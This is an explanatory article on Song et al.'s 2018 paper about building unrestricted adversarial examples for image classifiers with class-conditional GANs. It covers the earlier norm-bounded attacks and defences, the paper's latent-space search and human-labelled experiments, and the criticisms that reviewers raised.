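# Song et al. (2018), "Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models"

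## Adversarial examples and defences before May 2018

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), by Yang Song, Rui Shu and Stefano Ermon of Stanford University and Nate Kushman of Microsoft Research, is a machine-learning paper about how an attacker can make image classifiers err. These are programs that take a picture and output one label from a fixed list. By early 2018 researchers had built classifiers that kept much of their accuracy when someone altered an existing picture very slightly. Song and his colleagues attacked such classifiers with pictures that a neural network generated from scratch. An attack succeeded when people recognised the intended object but the classifier gave a different label. Researchers had not designed their defences for this case, because the field had settled a few years earlier on the much narrower problem of small changes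 to existing pictures.

### Small changes to an existing image

A classifier is a function f that assigns an image x one of k labels, f(x). The image is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, with one number per pixel in a grey image and three in a colour image. Many experiments of the period used two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers each), and CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. An ordinary network of the time labelled about 99% of the MNIST test digits correctly and could reach 95% on CIFAR-10.

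An adversarial example is an input that someone has made to cause a model to err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misclassify images by adding a hardly perceptible pattern, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same pattern could also mislead a second network that they had trained on different data. In the usual formulation, the attacker starts from a correctly classified image x and looks for an image x′ such that

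‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the difference between two images as a single number, and ε (epsilon) is the largest difference the attacker may make. An attack with this limit is called norm-bounded. The most common norm was l∞ (l-infinity), which measures the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, an attacker may change all 784 pixels of a digit, but each by at most a tenth of the full range. On CIFAR-10, a common limit was 0.031, or about 8 steps on a 256-level scale.

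Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. For an MNIST digit and ε = 0.1, the sum changes by 78 times the average size of a weight, although each pixel changes by only 0.1. They claimed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and tested this with an attack that takes a single step of size ε. At ε = 0.25, one of their MNIST networks mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits.

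Any claim of this sort needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and is allowed to do. Most of the work described here assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier's full design and weights and can make any change within ε.

Whether x′ is an adversarial example depends on its true label, which is whatever people see in it. If the bound keeps the change small enough, people see what they saw in x, so x′ keeps the label of x and no human has to check. Goodfellow and his co-authors acknowledged that their training replaced the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". A computer can then make and score any number of attacked images, and theorists have a precisely defined set of images to prove things about. But the norm only approximates human perception. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Exploring the Landscape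 of Spatial Robustness* that images close enough in norm look alike, but images that look alike may be far apart in norm. Justin Gilmer and colleagues made a broader critique of norm bounds later in 2018.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

By 2018, the standard norm-bounded attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which replaces Goodfellow's single step with many small ones. It relies on the loss, a number that is high when the classifier assigns the correct label low confidence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the following version with l∞.

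1. Pick a random starting image in which every pixel lies within ε of its value in x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign gives, for each pixel, the direction (brighter or darker) that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in that direction.
4. Reset any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

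In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the classifier's weights and y for the correct label, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

This climb is not guaranteed to end at the worst image within the bound. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at almost the same loss, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

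Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence, by training the classifier on attacked images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

PGD handles the inner maximum by searching for a change to each training image that raises the loss, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. The quality of the inner attack matters a lot. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against only one-step attacks. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the network kept 91% accuracy against the one-step attack but 7% against a repeated version. Training against PGD held up better. The best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the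 strongest attacks they tried. The CIFAR-10 result was a record, although more than half of the attacks still worked.

### Certified defences

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, since a better attack may exist. PGD searches for an image within the perturbation limit ε that gives a high loss, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst case. Adversarial training reduces this lower bound. Certified defences instead compute an upper bound on the error that any attack within ε can cause, and train the network to reduce it.

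*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounded the worst-case error of networks with one hidden layer. An attack works if it makes the margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, positive. Within the allowed box around x, the margin can rise by at most ε times the largest gradient in the box, measured by adding up the absolute values over all pixels. That largest gradient is too hard to compute, so the paper replaced it with an upper bound that semidefinite programming, an efficient kind of optimisation, can find. If the margin for every wrong class stays negative after adding ε times this bound, no attack within the box can succeed on that image. The paper's MNIST network made 4.2% errors on clean digits, and its certificate capped the error under attack at 35% for ε = 0.1. The PGD attack produced an error of about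 16%, so the true worst case lay between 16% and 35%.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, extended certification to deeper networks. They computed a simple convex region containing every output that the network could produce from inputs within ε of x. If the right class has the highest score throughout the region, no permitted change can cause a misclassification. On MNIST, again at ε = 0.1, they proved that the error could not exceed 5.8%. PGD caused 4.1% error on this network and 82% on a normally trained network of the same design. The method required a lot of computation, and they judged it infeasible for ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs. Even on small pictures of house numbers, with ε reduced to 0.01, the proven upper bound on error was slightly above 40%.

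A certificate proves that no picture within ε of a given image gets a different label, but not that the label is right. Wong and Kolter noted that the network "could still be predicting the wrong class", in which case the calculation may only establish that the error is stable. A certificate also doesn't cover changes larger than ε, or new pictures that are not within ε of a certified one. A missing certificate is weak evidence of danger, because the ceiling may be loose. Raghunathan and colleagues found that their method gave very loose ceilings for networks trained in other ways, including one that was quite robust to PGD.

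### The defences that fell in February 2018

A defence can also stop PGD without making the classifier robust. PGD needs a useful gradient, so a classifier that doesn't provide one will look robust even if there are misclassified images all around the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this was common. The paper first appeared in February, and its conference version examines nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on gradients being unusable for the attack. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

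Athalye and colleagues ran each defence as designed to get its output, but when computing the gradient they replaced any step that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, often one that just passes its input through unchanged. For defences that relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws. These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part, each under the threat model in its original paper.

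PixelDefend was among the six. Three of its five authors, Song, Kushman and Ermon, later wrote the 2018 paper on unrestricted examples. Its authors hypothesised that adversarial images are improbable and lie where the training data are sparse. To measure how probable an image is, they used PixelCNN, a generative model (a model of what images in a collection look like) that assigns a probability to any picture, pixel by pixel. PixelDefend "purifies" an image before classification. It goes through the pixels in order and sets each to its most probable value within a small range of the original. On CIFAR-10, against changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the authors reported 46% accuracy for an ordinary network with PixelDefend and 70% for one that also had adversarial training.

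The PixelDefend paper considered an attack on the whole system and judged it unlikely to work. The gradient vanished as it passed back through the purification step, and none of the 100 attack images generated in ten hours of computing succeeded. The paper also promised to release the code and invited others to try. Athalye and colleagues did so using their gradient substitution, and reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

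Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and could not invalidate its original claims. The more modest claims of the ninth defence, which is related to adversarial training, also held. The study did not test certified defences, but a correct proof guarantees that no attack within ε can succeed. Song, Shu, Kushman and Ermon called adversarial training and certified defences the strongest defences to date and targeted both.

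### Attacks outside the bound

Several researchers had already gone beyond the small bound. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter fooled face-recognition software with specially made eyeglasses, which change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest unchanged. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that people could not recognise, such as white noise, but that networks labelled as a lion or another familiar object with 99.99% confidence. These images have no true label, so they expose a different fault from the one in the formula above.

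Rotation and translation are the simplest case. Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height, and tried 775 combinations on each. In the final version of their study, the worst combination for each image cut the accuracy of standard networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10. Networks robust to small pixel changes were still vulnerable to these transformations. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that a one-pixel shift could still significantly change a state-of-the-art model's representation of about 40% of test images.

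### Generative adversarial networks

Attacks that use rotations or eyeglasses still start with an existing picture or face. Making a picture from scratch requires a generator, and *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the leading way to train one. ("Adversarial" here refers to a contest during training and is unrelated to adversarial examples.) A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and scores how likely each is to be real. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator gets better at producing images that score as real. Ideally, the generated images end up following the same distribution as the real ones, and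 the discriminator can do no better than chance.

After training, the discriminator can be discarded. The generator produces a new image for each new latent vector z, so a search over images can be done over z, a much shorter list of numbers. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used 64 numbers for MNIST. They trained an extra network, an inverter, to estimate the latent vector of an existing digit, then sampled vectors in a slowly widening neighbourhood around it until the generated image changed the classifier's prediction. One result was a 5 with a fainter vertical stroke, which the classifier labelled as a 3.

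Athalye and colleagues found something similar while attacking Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each input with the closest image its generator can make. Some of the generator's images nearly matched a given MNIST digit but received a different label. This counts against the idea that adversarial images are always improbable. In both cases, the search stayed near an existing image, so the researchers could use that image's label as the correct class for the new one. Song and his co-authors did not start from an existing image. They set the intended class with AC-GAN, a type of GAN whose generator takes the desired class as a second input.

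## The paper's definition and its search for misclassified images

Song and colleagues introduced their attack with the example of a stop sign. An attacker who can only alter an existing sign might add graffiti or stickers to make a self-driving car misclassify it. An attacker could also replace the sign with a new one made to fool the car's classifier. The new sign could be smaller or use a different font, so a limit on pixel changes wouldn't cover it, but drivers would still see a stop sign. They argued that "all inputs that fool the classifier without confusing humans" are potential security threats, and they wrote their definition to cover all such inputs.

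### Two definitions

Let I be the set of all digital images, and O the subset that look realistic to people. An oracle, o, labels each image in O as people would. The oracle is not defined for images outside O, such as white noise, whereas the classifier f labels every image in I. T is a set of test images from O.

The paper calls norm-bounded adversarial examples "perturbation-based" and defines the set of them as

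Aₚ = { x ∈ O : for some x′ ∈ T, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

So x must lie within ε of a test image x′ that the classifier labels correctly. People must give both images the same label, and the classifier must give x a different one. The set of unrestricted adversarial examples is

Aᵤ = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Every image in Aₚ is realistic and has o(x) ≠ f(x). These are the only conditions for Aᵤ, so it contains all of Aₚ, along with misclassified images that resemble nothing in the test set. Under this wider definition, the true label no longer comes from a nearby labelled image, so someone has to look at x and decide what it shows.

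The definition of Aᵤ doesn't require an attacker. If a classifier gets an ordinary test image wrong, that image counts as an unrestricted adversarial example, because it is realistic and f and o label it differently. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues labels 98.4% of unaltered test digits correctly, which leaves about 160 such examples among the 10,000 digits before any attack begins. The paper also assumes from the start that f and o differ, and therefore that Aᵤ isn't empty, so its experiments can only show how easily an attacker can find members of the set.

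Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made this overlap with ordinary error their main point. They argued that adversarial examples that stay among natural-looking images "are generalization errors", the usual failures of a model on new data. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that classifiers will misread some ordinary stop signs anyway, so the designers of self-driving cars need control systems that can cope with such errors. They agreed that attackers don't have to keep their changes small, although subtlety can sometimes help, and pointed out that knocking a stop sign over is easier than crafting a subtle adversarial one. Their argument supports the wider definition, though it makes the specially manufactured sign a less likely threat.

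### A generator with a class label

An attacker needs a way to produce images from O. Suppose a generator g takes a latent vector z and a label y and, as z varies, produces every realistic image of class y and nothing else. The attacker could then, in principle, list all of Aᵤ by finding every pair (z, y) for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. No real generator is this good, so Song and colleagues used AC-GAN as an approximation.

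Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, modified the standard GAN by giving the generator a class label along with its random numbers, z. They also gave the discriminator a second output, the auxiliary classifier, which predicts the class of the image. L_S measures how well the discriminator tells real images from generated ones, and L_C measures how well the auxiliary classifier identifies their classes. The discriminator is trained to maximise L_S + L_C, and the generator to maximise L_C − L_S. Their objectives therefore conflict over realism, but both reward images whose class is easy to recognise. Since the label fixes the class, z controls everything else, which for a digit might include the slant and thickness of the strokes.

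Song and colleagues used the Wasserstein version of GAN training, in which the discriminator gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability. They chose AC-GAN for its image quality and its "reliable conditioning", meaning its images usually belong to the requested class. That reliability depends on the data. When Odena, Olah and Shlens trained AC-GANs on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a separate network recognised the intended class in about 10% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real images at the same resolution. Song and colleagues used much easier classes: the ten digits in MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and female and male faces in CelebA (celebrity photographs).

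### The search

The attacker picks a source class, which people should see in the image, and a target class, which the classifier should report. The search changes only z and leaves the weights of the generator and the classifier fixed.

1. Draw a random latent vector z⁰, with each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Set z = z⁰.
2. Generate the image g(z, y_source) and compute a loss L, which is low when the image suits the attacker.
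3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to z, working back through the classifier and then the generator. Move z a small step in the direction that lowers L.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, between 100 and 500 in the paper's experiments.
5. If the classifier now gives the image the target label, keep it. Otherwise return to step 1 with a new z⁰.

This is a white-box attack, because step 3 needs the classifier's weights. The algorithm does not use the oracle. Song and colleagues hired people to label the images afterwards.

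The loss has three terms, L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where the attacker chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The first term is

L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)),

where f(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y for image x. L₀ falls towards zero as the classifier becomes confident in the target class. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the authors replaced the target class with whichever wrong class has the highest probability.

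The second term penalises moving too far from the starting point:

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε_z, 0 ).

Here m is the number of entries in z. Each entry can move by up to ε_z without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. The paper writes this allowance as ε, although it limits latent numbers and not pixels. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix misprints the difference as |zᵢ − zᵢ|, which is always zero. The main text and the conference poster by Song and colleagues have the correct formula.

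For example, suppose the latent vector has two numbers, with λ₁ = 50, ε_z = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0. At z⁰ the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.01, so the loss is −log 0.01 = 4.61. If moving the two numbers by 0.05 and 0.15 raises this probability to 0.9, L₀ drops to 0.11. Only the second move exceeds ε_z, by 0.05, so L₁ is 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, the penalty is 50 × 0.025 = 1.25 and the total loss is 1.36. If moves of 0.05 and 0.30 give the same probability, the excess is 0.20, the penalty is 5 and the total loss is 5.11. This is higher than the original 4.61, so the search favours the nearer point.

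The authors included L₁ mainly for variety. They wrote that without it, the search might end at the same image for each class every time, whereas random starting points give different images if the search stays near them. Staying close should also help preserve the class, since a good generator will usually produce a proper source-class image at z⁰. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, objected that the method is "still constrained by the input noise", and included closeness to a starting vector in their account of the definition. The objection applies only to the algorithm, because Aᵤ has no such condition. The constraint is also soft. L₁ averages over all the entries, so moving one entry of a 100-number vector by 0.30 would add only 0.1 to the loss. Stutz and colleagues used a similar search with a hard limit, resetting any entry that moved too far. They started from the latent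 vectors of real test images and trained a separate generator for each class.

The third term uses AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier, c:

L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)).

L₂ is low when c classifies the image as the source class. The term is needed because the attacker can lower L₀ in two ways. If the source class is 3 and the target is 8, the search may find a 3 that the classifier misclassifies, or a latent vector for which the generator produces an actual 8 despite its label. In the second case, the generator has failed and the classifier is correct. L₂ raises the loss in such cases, provided that c doesn't misclassify the same images as f. Song and colleagues hypothesised that the two are "relatively uncorrelated", but they didn't report a test of this, and both networks are trained on much the same labelled images. Wang and colleagues added that an image c classifies as the source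 class may still not look realistic to people. They cited Nguyen and colleagues, who had produced unrecognisable pictures that networks labelled with great confidence.

| Images | λ₁ | λ₂ | ε_z | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 or 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 or 500 |
| SVHN | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 200 or 300 |
| CelebA | 100 | 100 | 0.001 or 0.1 | 200 |

Song and colleagues list λ₂ as 0 for every MNIST attack, including all those on certified defences, so the auxiliary classifier helped train the generator but played no part in those searches. Only the generator's response to its label and the closeness to z⁰ kept the digits in their source class. On SVHN and CelebA, by contrast, L₂ had a very large weight. If the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the source class fell from 99% to 90%, the loss would rise by about 9.5, more than twice the reduction from raising the target probability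 from 0.01 to 0.9.

### Adding pixel noise

A generator can't produce every realistic image, so the authors also tried a noise-augmented attack that adjusts the pixels directly. It replaces g(z, y) with

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

Here τ contains one number for each pixel value, and the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel value can change by more than ε_attack. Gradient descent adjusts z and τ together, using the same three-part loss.

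The authors reasoned that small noise should not change how an image looks to people, and so should preserve its label. They set ε_attack to 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA but 0.3 on MNIST. The MNIST value is not small. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe MNIST digits that PGD had changed by up to 0.31 as "obviously altered".

The noise term also connects the method to the older attacks. Suppose the generator is a lookup table, in which z is a whole number and g(z, y) is the z-th test image of class y. If z⁰ is chosen at random from these numbers, λ₁ is infinitely large and λ₂ is 0, any move to another test image has an infinite penalty, so z stays at z⁰ and only the noise can change. The attacker then searches for a small change to an existing image that makes the classifier report the target class. This is similar to PGD's objective, although PGD enforces its limit by resetting pixels and usually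 lowers confidence in the correct class instead of raising it in a chosen one. The authors suggested that a suitable generator would also bring attacks such as the adversarial eyeglasses of 2016 into the framework. The framework is very broad because almost any procedure for producing images can count as a generator.

### Why the search might succeed

The paper's first explanation extends the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues from pixels to latent vectors. Consider a classifier with two classes, which decides between them by whether a score s is positive or negative. Assume that the generator is perfect and that the score of a generated image is nearly linear in z:

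s(g(z, y)) ≈ w · z + b.

As with pixels, many small shifts in the vector can then add up to a large change in the score. Song et al. put this change at ε_z · m, which assumes an average weight of size 1. With 100 entries and ε_z = 0.1, the score would change by 10, possibly enough to reverse the decision. The argument also assumes that the classifier is right "for all z⁰". Taken literally, that contradicts the conclusion, because the shifted vector is itself a possible z⁰. The assumption makes sense only for typical starting points.

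Near-linearity may not be needed. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a bound that holds for every classifier when a generator turns normally distributed latent vectors into images. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the images that a generator produces for one class. The bound then implies that at least 37% of latent vectors lie within a distance of 2 of a point where the classifier switches between right and wrong. A typical latent vector with 100 entries has a length of about 10. The theorem assumes the 1% error rate and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the errors, but it explains how a classifier with few errors can have one close to a large share of starting points. Fawzi et al. also found that classifiers are most robust, by this measure, when their boundaries in latent space are linear, so for a given share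 of misclassified images, a curved boundary leaves at least as many starting points close to an error.

Neither argument deals with an imperfect generator. When the classifier's answer differs from the label given to the generator, either of them could be wrong. The appendix to the paper argues that the classifier is more likely to be at fault, on the basis of a result about random matrices. Proposition 1 considers a matrix W that turns m inputs into n outputs. Its entries are independent random numbers, none larger than K in absolute value. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

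4εK √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n ) + εKm.

This limit is low when there are few inputs and many outputs. A generator turns a short latent vector z into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. Song et al. inferred that the generator should be more stable than the classifier, and that a small change in z is therefore more likely to make the classifier err than to make the generator produce the wrong class.

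The inference is weak, first because the proposition's bound is looser than one obtained by simple addition. If no entry exceeds K and no input changes by more than ε, then no output can change by more than εKm, without any assumption of randomness or independence. With εK = 1 and δ = 0.01, the proposition gives a limit of about 112 for a generator with 100 latent numbers and 784 pixels, while simple addition gives 100. For a classifier with 784 pixels and ten scores, the limits are about 1,613 and 784. The term containing n therefore adds nothing, although part of the paper's reasoning depends on it.

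The simpler limit still favours the generator if K is the same for both networks, but the argument doesn't show that it is. More importantly, a lower upper limit on a change doesn't mean the change itself is smaller. The argument also compares changes in pixels with changes in scores, and neither directly shows whether an image has changed class.

Real networks aren't random matrices either. Song and colleagues extended the result by treating each network as approximately linear around each input and assuming that the resulting matrix, the Jacobian, has bounded and independent entries. They acknowledged that these were strong assumptions and that the extension was "not rigorously proven". Independence is implausible for a generator, because neighbouring pixels change together when a stroke moves. Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*,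 measured the Jacobians of generators trained on MNIST and found that the generators were much more sensitive to some latent directions than others. At the points they examined in one generator, a small step in the most sensitive direction changed the image at least 400 times as much as an equal step in the least sensitive one. They didn't study the generators that Song and colleagues used, but such results make it risky to assume that a small change in z will leave the class unchanged.

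Human labelling gives more direct evidence on whether the generator or the classifier is at fault. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) generated MNIST digits with an ordinary GAN, without searching for errors, and selected those that a classifier labelled differently from the generator's intended class. People saw the intended digit in 66% of these images when any wrong label counted, and in an average of 58% when only a particular wrong label counted. The classifier was at fault more often than not, as Song and colleagues had argued, but in at least a third of cases people didn't see the intended digit either.

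## What the experiments measured and what the reviewers objected to

Song and colleagues relied on people to decide whether each attack had worked. Their main success rates mostly measure these judgements, because the search had already discarded every image that the classifier labelled as the class the image was meant to show.

### The images and the human check

The experiments used MNIST, SVHN (73,257 training and 26,032 test images of house numbers from Google Street View) and CelebA (202,599 images of faces). Song et al. avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, because digits and gender are less ambiguous for people to label.

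Song et al. trained the generator on every image in each dataset, including the test images and, for SVHN, 531,131 extra images. They trained their own classifiers on only the training images. They assumed that attackers can get many images, which is reasonable, but the SVHN generator had more than eight times as much data as the classifier it was used to attack.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at each image and chose a class, or "N/A" if the image did not look legitimate or fitted no class. The majority vote became the true label. When Song et al. tried this on real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. They did not report a similar check for house numbers or faces.

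Workers found the generated images harder to label. All five agreed on only about 40% to 55% of them, depending on the collection, so many images counted as successes even though at least one worker had given a different answer.

### Attacks on certified classifiers

Song and colleagues first tested the certified MNIST networks of Raghunathan and colleagues and of Wong and Kolter. For each network, they generated 1,000 images per digit that the network misclassified, accepting any wrong label and adding no pixel noise. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made against the Raghunathan network and 88.8% of those made against the Wong and Kolter network. Song and colleagues listed these rates beside the certified upper limits on the success rate of norm-bounded attacks with ε = 0.1, which were 35.0% and 5.8%.

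The attack rates and the ceilings have different denominators. Wong and Kolter's 5.8% is a share of all test images, including the 1.8% that their network gets wrong without an attack. The 88.8% is a share of the generated images that had already fooled the network. The algorithm discarded failed searches and started again, and Song and colleagues did not report how often this happened. If only one search in a thousand had succeeded, they would have needed about a million searches per digit, but the reported rate could still have been 88.8%.

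The rate therefore measures how often people see the intended digit once the network has failed, not how often the network fails. The experiment does show that the search can find thousands of such images. Dunn and colleagues, who retrained the generator itself to fool one of Wong and Kolter's networks, measured success in much the same way and got 80%.

The result for the digit 1 was much weaker than the averages suggest. People accepted only 48.3% of the intended 1s made against Raghunathan's network and 57.3% of those made against Wong and Kolter's. Every other digit scored above 80%, and without the 1s the averages would be 90.8% and 92.3%. Song and colleagues did not explain the difference. Perhaps, because a 1 is usually a single stroke, a change that fools the classifier can easily make it look like another digit or make it unrecognisable.

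### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

The next test used three classifiers trained to resist PGD. One was the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The other two were ResNets, a common type of deep network, which Song and colleagues trained on SVHN and CelebA. This time the attacks were targeted, with 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. CelebA has only two such pairs, so its rates are based on far fewer images than those for MNIST and SVHN.

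| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | PGD success | Generated images, success | With pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song et al. included the PGD results to show that the classifiers were robust to ordinary attacks. The SVHN classifier was not, since PGD succeeded more than half the time with changes of at most 0.03. The MNIST figure of 10.4% was the best public result against the Mądry network at ε = 0.3. The CelebA rate for generated images should be read with some caution because there are only two classes, so a worker who couldn't tell them apart would still guess the intended one about half the time.

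Song and colleagues cautioned that the PGD rates are "not directly comparable" with their own because PGD could aim for any wrong label, which made its task easier, but could make only small changes, which made it harder. The denominators differ here too, because PGD was run on a fixed set of test images and every failure counted, whereas the generative attack could discard its failures.

NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, published three anonymous reviews. The third reviewer called the results against both kinds of defence "somewhat misleading", because the defences were designed for a different threat model, and asked the authors to say explicitly that the evaluation was not fair. Song and colleagues had written in the first public version, titled *Generative Adversarial Examples*, that their images "can easily bypass" defences that stop existing attacks. In the NeurIPS abstract, they dropped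 "easily" and described the defences as "designed for traditional adversarial attacks". They also added to the final text that fooling a certified network in this way does not mean its defence is broken. This is correct, because none of the generated images contradicts a certificate.

### Transfer to other classifiers

An attacker who doesn't have the target classifier's weights can make images against a different classifier and hope that they also fool the target. To test this, Song and colleagues took the MNIST images they had made against the Mądry network, kept those in which people saw the intended digit, and gave them to five other classifiers.

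| Classifier | Accuracy on real digits | On generated digits | On generated digits with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

The selection problem does not affect these figures, because Song et al. had not screened the images against the classifiers in the table. Accuracy fell most on Wong and Kolter's network, from 98.2% to 63.0%. That drop required pixel noise of up to 0.3, three times the ε at which Wong and Kolter had certified the network. Without noise, accuracy fell to 84.3%.

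On the images without noise, both certified networks were less accurate than the two networks with ordinary training. Their guaranteed resistance to small changes evidently gave them no advantage on these digits. Other differences, such as their design, may also have lowered their accuracy.

Song and colleagues did not report how the five classifiers performed on digits that the same generator produced without a search for errors. Some of the lost accuracy may come from generated digits being harder to classify than real ones, even without such a search.

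### How real the images looked

PGD can also defeat a certified network if ε is large enough. Song and colleagues argued that the resulting images would look obviously altered and tested this on MNIST. They raised ε to 0.31 against Raghunathan's network and 0.2 against Wong and Kolter's, which gave PGD success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%, close to those of their own attack. They then paired each adversarial image with a random real digit and asked people to pick out the synthetic one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

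People found the generated digits harder to spot than the PGD images. They picked out the generated image 76.8% of the time for Raghunathan's network and 78.2% for Wong and Kolter's, compared with 92.9% and 87.6% for PGD. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they actually recognised the generated image in about 54% and 56% of pairs, and the PGD image in about 86% and 75%. Song et al. expected the gap to grow as generators and defences improved.

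This result matters because the paper's definition covers only images that look realistic to people. The "N/A" button let workers reject an image that did not look legitimate, but a digit can pass that test and still be easy to tell from a real one. Dunn and colleagues later dropped the realism requirement and counted any misclassified image with a recognisable class as an unrestricted adversarial example.

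The first reviewer thought that some of the generated digits also looked tampered with or distorted, and doubted that the comparison with PGD was informative. PGD's noise is easy to see against MNIST's plain black backgrounds. The reviewer said the PGD images "just look like MNIST digits with a fuzzed background", so people could spot them without finding the digit itself any less natural. The reviewer suggested repeating the test on a dataset with richer backgrounds, such as CIFAR-10. The final paper has no such test, so it remains unclear how much of the advantage over PGD depends on MNIST's black backgrounds.

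### Earlier attacks with generative networks

The second reviewer initially recommended rejection for lack of originality, citing two earlier uses of GANs that the authors had not discussed. The first was AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, had introduced in January. (The reviewers call it "Song et al", after its last author, Dawn Song, who is not an author of the paper under review.)

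AdvGAN's generator G takes an existing image x and produces a change G(x) to add to it. Training minimises

L_adv + α L_GAN + β max( ‖G(x)‖₂ − c, 0 ),

averaged over the training images. L_adv is low when the target classifier gives x + G(x) the wrong label that the attacker wants. L_GAN rewards changed images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. The last term penalises changes larger than c, measured by the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. It resembles the penalty that Song and colleagues placed on latent vectors that move too far from their starting point. AdvGAN, however, limits the change to an existing picture, and the experiments capped it at 0.3 per pixel on MNIST.

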